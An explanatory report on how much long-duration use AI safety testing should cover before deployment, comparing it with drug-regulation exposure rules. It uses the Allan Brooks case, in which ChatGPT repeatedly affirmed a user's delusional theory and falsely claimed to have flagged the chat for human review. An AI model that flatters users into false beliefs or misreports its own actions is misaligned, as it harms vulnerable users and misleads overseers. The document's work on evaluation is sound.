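# How much long-duration use AI safety evaluation must cover before a model is deployed

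## Why the length of use matters for safety testing

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually runs safety tests to measure how often the model behaves in harmful ways. Most of these tests consist of one message and one reply, or a handful of each. Some people use the released model for many hours a day over weeks or months, and the results of short tests may not apply to such long use. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 are among the best-documented examples of this kind of use.

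Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He began by asking ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he contacted security agencies to warn them. His conversation ran to more than 5,000 exchanges and 300 hours over 21 days, about 14 hours a day, according to a *New York Times* article that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT generated more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

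Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He describes nearly a month of encouragement from ChatGPT. When Brooks stopped believing it and wanted to report the problem, ChatGPT generated assurances that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. Adler also found that OpenAI's automatic safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI could therefore have used its existing tools to score a similar conversation produced in a test.

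The early replies gave little warning of the flattery that followed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the *Times*, called their tone "pretty straightforward and accurate." Brooks stopped believing the theory after he described all of it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, in a fresh conversation. Gemini's answer put the chance of its being true near zero.

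The reporters then gave excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation to two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had each generate the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, regardless of which part of the conversation the excerpt came from. Gemini thus endorsed a theory over a series of messages that it had rejected when Brooks presented it in one, although the experiment was informal and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, so reproducing the failure did not require a long transcript. But the conversation those messages came from took 300 hours of real use to generate, and testers working before release have no such conversation to take excerpts from.

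One case shows little about how common the problem is, and this one is disputed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The popular label "AI psychosis" does not help resolve this, because it is not a clinical diagnosis, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out. But other people have had similar experiences, and Brooks now moderates a support group for them together with a man who recognised his own story in the *Times* article (Michigan Public, 2026).

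*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's response that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved it. Newer models do seem better. When Stanford University researchers replayed stretches of real delusional conversations to a range of them, every model showed less delusional and sycophantic (flattering, over-agreeable) behaviour than the original chats, but none was free of the behaviours the researchers tested for.

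### What OpenAI said about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a blog post about users in distress, OpenAI wrote that its "safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI added that it was working on the same problem across separate conversations, so that someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another still gets an appropriate response.

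Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations runs against that tendency, which is a reason to take it seriously. But OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes before the safeguards weaken, or in what share of long conversations they fail, and testers need both numbers. The company has since changed its models and begun to publish results from longer tests.

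Microsoft noticed the problem before OpenAI did. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing material late in a long session with a journalist in 2023. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and for a time it capped their length.

### What a short test covers

In the simplest pre-deployment safety evaluation, a tester writes hundreds of messages that might draw out harmful behaviour, sends each one to the model, and has a person or a second model label each reply as acceptable or not. An unacceptable reply counts as a failure, provided the tester specified beforehand what to count. The developer compares the failure rate with that of earlier models or with its own limit, then decides whether to release the model or fix it first.

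A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Salmani and Lewis (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that conversational safety evaluations often consist of a single harmful prompt, or one turn. Newer methods tend to use five turns, according to Morrin, because five can catch some behaviours that appear late and are still few enough to label reliably. But harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. More broadly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

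The number of turns matters because a chatbot generates each reply by processing the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Its internal parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not learn from a conversation as a person would. The context window limits how much text the model can process at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software around the model has to drop or summarise the older parts. At the average length of Brooks's exchanges, the input would grow from a sentence or two at turn one to more than 100,000 words at turn 500 of the same conversation, most of them written by the model. A good result at turn one is therefore evidence about how the model behaves with a nearly empty context.

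Starting a new chat used to clear the context, but many products now have a memory feature that stores information from earlier conversations and inserts it into later ones. ChatGPT gained one a few months before Brooks asked about pi, and it was on by default. Toner told the *Times* that a fresh chat is therefore "actually not fresh". Some reports of delusional conversations date from around the time the feature arrived, but the timing alone does not show that memory caused them.

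Memory makes it necessary to look beyond a single session, meaning one continuous conversation or one run by an AI agent on a task. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little or no human input. Its context fills up too, mostly with records of its own actions.) *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how harmful use divides into conversations. It draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, or seven turns. The mean was about 82 messages, because a minority of conversations ran very long, and each person's log held more than 20,000 messages on average. Even among these people, the typical conversation was not much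 longer than the tests that Morrin criticises, and much of the length of their use came from returning often.

Most people use chatbots far less than heavy users, defined here as the top few percent by time spent or messages sent. Researchers use different cut-offs, and the choice greatly affects who counts as a heavy user.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A test may find no problems either because the model is safe or because the tester ran too few trials, stopped each trial too early, or tested with the wrong users.

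A test with too few trials will miss failures that are rare per session or per user. OpenAI has estimated, in a figure cited by PolitiFact, that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. But a tester who drew 500 users at random would have a nearly even chance of including none of them, and would then learn nothing about how the model treats them.

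Trials that are too short will miss delayed failures, which appear or become more frequent only after long use. For example, a tester could have asked ChatGPT Brooks's opening question about pi in ten thousand new conversations and very probably seen nothing wrong.

In many safety tests, the tester plays an adversary who wants something forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Testers learn little from this about how the model will treat a man who asks in good faith, more than 50 times, whether he is fooling himself.

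These gaps need different remedies, because work on one does little to close the others. Ten thousand more one-turn trials would help estimate behavior at turn one more precisely, but would tell us nothing more about turn 500. A single conversation of 5,000 turns would show what can happen late in a conversation, but only with one kind of user. Drug regulators faced the same problem long ago, which is why they ask for both a minimum number of patients and a minimum time on the drug.

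### Changes in the model and changes in the person

Over weeks of use, the model's behaviour can change as its context fills, and the user's state can change too. Testers have to use different methods to study each change.

The evidence on the model's side includes the *Times* experiment with the excerpts and the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, where messages in which the chatbot describes itself as sentient are much more common in longer conversations. But long context does not always make behaviour worse. 404 Media attributes the growing risk in longer chats to only "some" models. In a test of 12-turn scenarios that Morrin describes, the better models confirmed the user's delusions less, and offered help earlier and more steadily, as the conversation grew more worrying. A developer therefore cannot account for length by lowering every short-test result by a standard amount, because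 one model's result might need to be lowered a lot and another's raised.

Chat logs show less of what happens to the person. During his three weeks, Brooks skipped meals, slept less and used more cannabis, but labels on individual replies would not have recorded this. Jared Moore, the lead researcher on the chat-log study, read Brooks's transcript for the *Times* and found it "never that disturbing" in itself, although the psychological harm was clear to him. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly argues that each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole points to a person losing touch with reality. Morrin argues from clinical experience that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. To detect this kind of change, researchers have to follow people over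 time and ask about their sleep, their certainty and their contact with others.

The two changes can also drive each other. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce false beliefs, deepen the apparent relationship and leave the user more isolated. Their support includes computer simulations, which show that such a loop could work but don't measure how often it occurs. If they are right, a test that replays a fixed list of user messages will miss part of the effect, because a real user's messages would change in response to the chatbot's replies.

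It is harder to say whether long use makes people unwell or people who are becoming unwell use chatbots for longer. The psychiatrist who reviewed Brooks's chat counted the long hours as a sign of mania. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but they acknowledge that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy engagement. Their logs can't be used to tell which, because they come only from people who reported harm, with no comparison group of equally heavy users who were fine. If long use is mainly a symptom, developers should focus on including vulnerable people in their tests, but if it is a cause, they also need to follow ordinary users for weeks.

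The product may also change during long-term use. The family of Zane Shamblin, a Texas student who died by suicide in July 2025, is suing OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, they say his casual chats about recipes and coursework turned into intense emotional exchanges after the company released a new model, GPT-4o. If that account is right, a test of the model he started with would not have covered the one he later used.

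A developer can test for changes in the model fairly quickly, because a computer can play the user and run through thousands of turns without the breaks a person would need. Testing for changes in a person over three weeks of use takes three weeks, and a six-month study may not finish before the model is taken off sale.

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to decide how much use to observe in testing. This amount is called exposure, and it is measured by the number of people or sessions and how long each is observed. The developer needs to work out how much exposure would reveal a failure, given how rare it is and how long it takes to appear. They also need to determine which users to observe and which failures no practical test will find before release.

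## What drug regulators require before approval

Before a company can sell a new drug, a regulator has to decide whether enough people have taken it for long enough. For drugs that patients take for years, regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan share a guideline called E1. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common testing standards, endorsed it on 27 October 1994, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) edition, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The European Medicines Agency's web page, *ICH E1 Population exposure*, still lists that version as current.

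E1 covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, such as asthma. Long-term means more than six months of use, continuous or on and off. Regulators usually accept less evidence for drugs against deadly diseases, because those patients have more to lose by waiting.

Under E1, about 1,500 people should take the drug before approval. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for at least a year.

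### The reason for each number

The European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995) links each period of use to the kind of harm it should reveal. The last column below adds the zero-failure bound, the highest rate of harm compatible, at 95% confidence, with having seen none. It is about 3 divided by the number of people observed.

| Time on the drug | People | What regulators want to learn | Zero-failure bound |
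|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including short-term use | About 1,500 | How often the more common short-term harms occur | 0.2% |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | Whether common harms become more or less frequent, and whether delayed harms affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year | 100 | Whether serious harms begin or get worse after six months | 3% |

The six-month group is the largest of the long-term groups because the evidence available in 1994 suggested that most harms first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment. Six months should therefore be enough to show the usual pattern of harms over time. A harm that affects 1% of patients has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 300 people, as does one that affects 0.5% of patients among 600 people.

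Regulators also worried that some serious harms might start only after six months, but they did not know how common such harms were. The guideline calls the choice of size for the one-year group "to a large extent a judgement". If none of the 100 people in that group has a serious adverse event, regulators can be reasonably confident that the true rate over a year is no higher than 3%. That is a weak assurance, because for a drug with a million long-term users, 3% would be 30,000 people a year.

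E1 gives no calculation for the total of 1,500, but the number fits its stated aims. Regulators expect to know a good deal about harms that affect around 1% of patients within three months, and about 15 cases of such a harm would occur among 1,500 people treated for that long. Regulators do not expect to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of appearing at least once among 1,500 people, but one or two cases would reveal little about how often it happens or who is at risk.

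Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, object that E1 gives no reasons for choosing 300 and 100. This is only partly fair, since the guideline states what each group can detect, but it does not explain why regulators should be satisfied with ruling out a 3% rate of serious harm rather than a 1% rate.

### Which use counts

The people in the six-month and one-year groups must take the drug at the doses intended for patients. A thousand people on a tenth of the normal dose would add little evidence about the normal dose.

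The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), which is advice rather than law, is stricter about who counts towards the 1,500. Only people who took the drug in multiple-dose studies should count, because many important harms, such as liver damage, do not appear after a single dose. This includes people who took more than the company's final proposed dose, because their results are highly informative. The 2004 draft also asked for a reasonable number of long-term users at the highest proposed dose. The final version asks only for doses "generally in the therapeutic range", so a company could in principle meet it with few people at the top dose.

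Companies often report only the share of patients who had each harm, which doesn't show when the harm occurred. The FDA suggests dividing the study into intervals and calculating the risk in each one. This gives a curve of the hazard, which is the probability of a first event in the next stretch of use. The curve may fall because patients are adapting to the drug, or because the most susceptible people were harmed early or dropped out, leaving a hardier group. The FDA therefore wants companies to find out why people leave a study.

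Some harms also go unnoticed unless someone asks about them. For drugs that act on the brain, the FDA recommends specific tests for effects on mood, thinking and motor skills, because routine monitoring tends to underestimate or miss them.

### When regulators ask for more, or accept less

E1 lists four situations in which a company may need more people or longer studies:

- **Suspected late effects.** Animal studies, similar drugs or the way the body processes the drug may suggest that harms will appear late or get worse with time.
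- **A known specific risk.** A similar drug may have caused a rare serious harm, or an early trial may have produced a worrying case, so regulators want to know its rate.
- **A small or uncertain benefit.** The drug may relieve only minor symptoms, help only a fraction of those who take it, or have a benefit that is hard to measure.
- **A high background rate.** Patients may already suffer often from the harm in question, so that only a large trial can show whether the drug adds to it.

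The FDA adds two more exceptions, saying a larger study may be appropriate when healthy people will take the product, as with a vaccine, or when a safe and effective alternative already exists. Australia's regulator, the TGA, warns that the list of exceptions is not exhaustive and asks companies to consider in each case whether they have enough participants.

When a health problem is common even without the drug, a study also needs a comparison group. If a drug seems to cause a type of liver failure that almost never occurs on its own, a few well-documented cases are enough to raise concern. But if elderly patients have heart attacks while taking a drug, researchers can't tell whether the drug contributed without a comparison group, which long-term drug studies often lack.

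Under E1, fewer people may also be acceptable when few patients have the disease. Because Japan requires companies to monitor a drug after it goes on sale, it accepts between 500 and 1,500 people, depending on what is already known about the drug and its class. Companies can usually apply for approval with six-month data. The United States and Japan require the one-year data before they approve the drug, while the European guideline allows companies to submit that data after approval.

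### How well the rule has worked

Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 200 new medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. Excluding those for rare diseases, the median medicine had been tested on 1,708 people. The researchers counted 1,000 people as enough for the E1 total, and on that basis about 80% of the 84 medicines for chronic use met the E1 numbers.

*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for 498 medicines approved between 2011 and 2023. It reports that the share of chronic-use medicines below the recommended level rose from 20% to 46%. Missing data may explain much of the rise. Of the 71 medicines counted as below that level, only 14 are known to have had fewer than 300 people on them for six months. The other 57 had no usable six-month figure, although 13 of them also fell short because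 fewer than 1,000 people had taken them in total. In the earlier study, only 6 of the 84 medicines lacked a six-month figure, so it is unclear whether companies follow the guideline less than they used to.

Many safety problems still come to light after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017; abstract reproduced in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a public safety notice. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. A product's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the rate of events of other products, after the researchers adjusted for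 other differences.

The one-third figure is not the rule's failure rate. Regulators never expected 1,500 people to reveal harms rarer than 1 in 1,000, so they expected some later discoveries, and Downing's group also included drugs outside E1's scope. But the wait of about four years matters because patients were taking these products during that time without knowing about the risk. According to MDedge, the researchers noted that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

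Duijnhoven and colleagues propose raising the long-term groups to between 1,000 and 1,500 people. Following 1,000 people for a year would lower the zero-failure bound from 3% to 0.3%. They acknowledge that a larger requirement could delay new medicines and would still not catch everything. Their example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that appeared to raise the odds of a heart attack by 43%. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison group had heart attacks. A trial would need about 60,000 people, half of them taking the drug, to detect an increase of that size reliably.

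### A delayed harm and a hidden one

Fialuridine, an experimental hepatitis B drug, shows that a short trial can miss a drug's serious toxicity. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four earlier trials had identified no toxicity. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* recounts that 67 patients had taken the drug for two to four weeks without signs of liver damage. Tests in mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks also showed no toxicity, even at doses hundreds of times higher than those given to people, according to *TGN1412*, a review of failed drug trials.

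In 1993, researchers gave fialuridine to 15 patients for longer than in earlier trials. Seven developed irreversible liver failure after 9 to 13 weeks. Five died and two survived with liver transplants, according to *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*. The drug interferes with the copying of DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Some patients became ill only after they stopped taking it. Researchers then re-examined four deaths that had followed the earlier trials, three of them from liver disease, and suspected that fialuridine had contributed.

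This harm affected nearly half of the patients in the longer trial. Finding no liver damage in 67 people would normally be good evidence that the rate was below about 5%, but only for the first few weeks. Treating a thousand more people for four weeks would have made that estimate more precise but might still have revealed nothing about week 13.

The evidence is weak that the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is another case of delayed harm, although it is more famous and writers often present it as one. Sandra Kweder, then a senior FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken rofecoxib in studies before its approval in May 1999. That is more than three times the E1 total, and the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the APPROVe trial found that it raised the risk of both.

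The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,587 people. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, reports that 59 people on the drug and 34 on the placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a death from certain causes, mainly cardiovascular. The results were consistent with an early increase in risk, although Merck had earlier argued in court that the risk began only after 18 months. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper that supported Merck's claim because of a statistical error by Merck. The journal deleted two references to the delay and weakened two others (Prakash, *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction*, 2006). A statistical consultant to the journal concluded that the data could not show a shorter course to be safe (NEJM, 2006).

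An earlier trial, VIGOR, also found more heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib. It compared a high dose of the drug with another painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people for an average of about seven months. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result alone could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

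Rofecoxib's heart risk was hard to detect mainly because heart attacks are common in people who take painkillers. At the rates in APPROVe, 100 people followed for a year would have had about one serious event whether or not they took the drug. A large comparison group would have helped more than a longer trial.

Better use of medical records might also have revealed the danger sooner. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British patient records to compare each patient's use of the drug shortly before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. It found a signal of higher risk within two years of the drug's launch, about three years before Merck withdrew it. More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by the time it was withdrawn.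 In a separate analysis, the risk was clearly higher only after three months of continuous use, so duration may have mattered, though over months rather than a year and a half.

Harm can also outlast the treatment. Bouwman and colleagues describe ingenol mebutate, a gel for a skin condition, which 1,165 people tried before its approval in 2012, none of them for more than three days. The gel left the EU market in 2020 because of a link to skin cancer. For a drug like this, researchers have to keep following people after they stop using it.

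### Where the comparison with AI holds

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician who has worked on clinical trials argues for borrowing methods from drug testing. Drug companies set an acceptable rate of harm, then study enough people to estimate the actual rate. The physician argues that AI developers mostly rely on small teams of experts who try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and that one team's failure does not show the next would fail too. Drug-testing statistics could also apply to AI. If about 3,000 independent attempts all failed, developers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed.

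Neither that reasoning nor the lesson of fialuridine depends on biology. A developer that runs thousands of one-turn tests is much like researchers who treated many patients for a few weeks. If developers followed the FDA's rule that single-dose studies do not count, they would have to exclude most one-turn tests from their total when judging the safety of long use.

A general-purpose chatbot would also fall under several of E1's exceptions. OpenAI has written that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which amounts to a suspected late effect. Delusional spirals with earlier chatbots are a known specific risk. Many users are healthy, an older model is often available as an alternative, and some users will experience suicidal thoughts or psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot. A regulator applying E1's logic would therefore ask for more testing than E1's standard numbers.

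The FDA's advice on comparison groups helps to separate two kinds of AI failure. A tester needs only one case to know that a model is at fault when it falsely claims to have flagged a conversation for human review, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. But if a user sleeps badly or becomes convinced of a false theory during a month-long study, the tester needs to know how often this happens to similar people who don't use the model. The rosiglitazone calculation suggests that such a study could need tens of thousands of people if the harm is uncommon and the model makes it only somewhat more likely.

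### Where the comparison fails

There are good reasons to doubt that AI developers should copy the drug rule, and some of them suggest less testing before release.

The best argument for less testing is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's own computers, within hours. A drug already in people's homes is harder to recall, and fialuridine went on harming patients after they stopped taking it. When mistakes are easier to reverse, it makes sense to leave more to be learned after release, as Japan does with drugs. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot take back the copies. Withdrawal also does nothing for someone who has already been harmed, and it helps others only if the developer notices the problem. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than five years although British records could have revealed the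 danger much earlier. AI companies are better placed to notice problems because they can search conversations directly, although conversations reveal only part of what happens to users. For drugs, Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that voluntary reports miss over 90% of serious reactions.

Another objection is that E1's time periods come from experience with drugs. Six months seemed sufficient because most known side effects had appeared by then. Nobody has comparable evidence for chatbots, so a six-month rule for AI would look precise but be largely arbitrary. A year-long study might also outlast the model it tested.

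A drug's intended use is also much easier to define than a chatbot's. A company proposes a dose, a disease and a group of patients, and tests that combination. Chatbot users decide how long to spend talking, which for Brooks was about 14 hours a day, and they may ask about tax returns and suicide on the same day. The physician's answer is to restrict models to narrower uses that developers can test properly, but that would give up much of what makes general models valuable. An alternative that gives up less is to name the failures that matter most and measure each one in the kind of use where it is likely to occur.

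The physician also concedes that drug trials are not built to detect misuse. Patients don't normally try to turn a drug into a weapon, but some users try to do this with AI. Testing for such misuse with 3,000 attempts by groups with a budget of $1 million each would cost about $3 billion, roughly a hundred times the physician's figure for a large drug trial. But an online game that challenged people to trick a chatbot attracted more than a million sessions. The number of trials a tester can afford therefore depends heavily on which failure they are looking for.

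Other differences between drugs and AI are reasons to test more. People start taking a new drug gradually, as doctors learn about it, and their bodies react to it in different ways. A developer can give a new model to all its users on the same day, and any flaw is then present in every conversation. A model can also have far more users. A harm that affected 1 in 1,000 people would have reached about 80,000 rofecoxib users over five years. At the same rate, it would reach about 800,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, possibly within weeks. It is hard to see why a developer should accept E1's limit of 1 in 1,000 for a serious harm at that scale.

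More extensive testing is also much easier for AI, at least for testing how the model behaves. A drug company must find and care for every patient, and it can't speed up a year of observation. An AI developer can run thousands of long simulated conversations at once and finish in days. E1's numbers partly reflect the cost and difficulty of human trials, so they are a poor guide to how many simulated conversations are enough.

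Simulation does not shorten studies of real users, though. Even if a study followed 100 people for a year and found no serious problems, 3% of users could still be harmed.

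## How many trials a rare failure requires

The 3% limit for 100 people comes from a short calculation that also works for AI models. Before using it, a tester has to decide what counts as one trial, such as a single reply, a whole conversation, a user, or one user's activity over a month (a user-month). The same failure can look rare by one measure and fairly common by another.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of weekly users. A tester who drew 1,500 messages at random would have a 14% chance of including at least one with possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with a 65% chance for 1,500 random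 users each observed for a week. These rates describe users rather than failures of the model, but failure rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per user.

If a model failed in 1 of every 10,000 replies, and each reply were independent, about 0.07% of seven-turn conversations and 1% of 100-turn conversations would contain a failure. Among users with 1,000 turns a month, about 9.5% would see at least one failure in a given month.

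Real failures tend to bunch together, so this simple conversion doesn't hold. Suppose that 10,000 conversations of 100 turns contain 100 bad replies, a rate of 1 in 10,000 replies. If each bad reply falls in a different conversation, 1% of conversations contain a failure. If all 100 fall in the same conversation, as they might in a delusional spiral, the share is 0.01%, but one person is in serious trouble. Testers should therefore count conversations or users when harm builds up over many replies. A rate per reply suits failures where a single reply does the harm, such as usable instructions for a weapon.

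Developers do not always publish enough data to calculate the failure rate that matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which lists harmful output for four of 328 prompts. The testers generated five replies to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that may lead to harm (0.33% to 3.09%, at 95% confidence), but not the share of replies that are harmful.

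### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the value of p that makes a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

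The table gives exact values. Its last column treats each trial as one user observed for one week and applies the bound to the 700 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

| Trials without a failure | Zero-failure bound | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure | People affected each week if the true rate were at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% | 21 million |
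| 300 | 0.99% | 26% | 7 million |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 78% | 1.4 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Almost 100% | 7,000 |

A failure that affects 1 in 100,000 users a week would affect about 7,000 people every week, but a test with 1,500 trials, the E1 total for drugs, would have only a 1.5% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 user-weeks.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits the rule to Louis in 1981 and to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 1983 article imagined a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's rate, so 167 patients were too few to show that the new agent was as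 safe as the old one. Showing that would take about 2,000 patients with no serious reactions. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients.

The chance that the true rate is below a 95% bound depends partly on what the tester knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. Winkler and colleagues argue for including such knowledge. They reworked the X-ray example on the assumption that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 5% chance of being more than five times as risky. The 167 clean results then put the 95% limit at 0.11% instead of 1.8%, but the starting assumption alone gave a limit of 0.75%. An AI developer could similarly start from its previous model's failure rate, but a change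 in training might make that rate a poor guide. The developer would also have an interest in choosing a favourable starting point.

The cautious bound can also cause mistakes when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies. Using the zero-failure bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while the paper's best estimate was 5.3%. A developer could similarly dismiss a safety monitor's first alarm by assuming the highest false-alarm rate that its clean record allows.

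### Getting more from each trial

Testers need far fewer trials if they can look where failures are likely. Suppose a model responds badly to one in ten of the weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This failure would affect 7 in 100,000 users a week, and testers would need about 43,000 random user-weeks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they could sample only people with such signs, they would need 29 user-weeks.

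Before release, OpenAI runs the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of several mental health topics, chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. It warns that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. To estimate a rate for all users, a tester would need a representative sample of the risky conversations and a good estimate of how common they are. The tester would still miss failures that affect people who show no signs of trouble.

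The labels must be accurate too. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure and the labelling model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. People can check the flagged conversations, but they won't see the failures the model missed. If it misses half of them, 3,000 conversations with no confirmed failures provide no more evidence than 1,500 accurately labelled ones would. Asking the same model to label each item again adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

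Most developers test for many failures at once, which increases the chance that at least one reassuring result is wrong. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the failures. With 20 failures, each gets 0.25%, the bound becomes about 6/n, and the test needs twice as many trials.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, combine such corrections with a formal test for absence. The tester chooses a maximum acceptable rate beforehand, then checks whether the results support the conclusion that the true rate is lower. In their sequential version, the tester updates the evidence as trials come in and stops once it is strong enough in either direction, which saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent. They also found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to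 support the policy claims that went with them.

### Why turns are not independent trials

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but turns in the same conversation are not. If a chatbot endorses a user's theory at turn 40, that endorsement affects both the user's next message and the chatbot's next reply. A tester who sees 100 good replies in one conversation has therefore learned little about how often other conversations go wrong.

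Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of turns in each conversation and r is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. If r is 0, the turns are independent, and if r is 1, they all have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would provide about as much information.

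For example, a tester might run 50 conversations of 100 turns each, with a correlation of 0.3 between turns in the same conversation. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 5,000 turns are equivalent to about 163 independent trials. If no turn fails, the zero-failure bound is about 1.8%, instead of the 0.06% that 5,000 independent trials would give.

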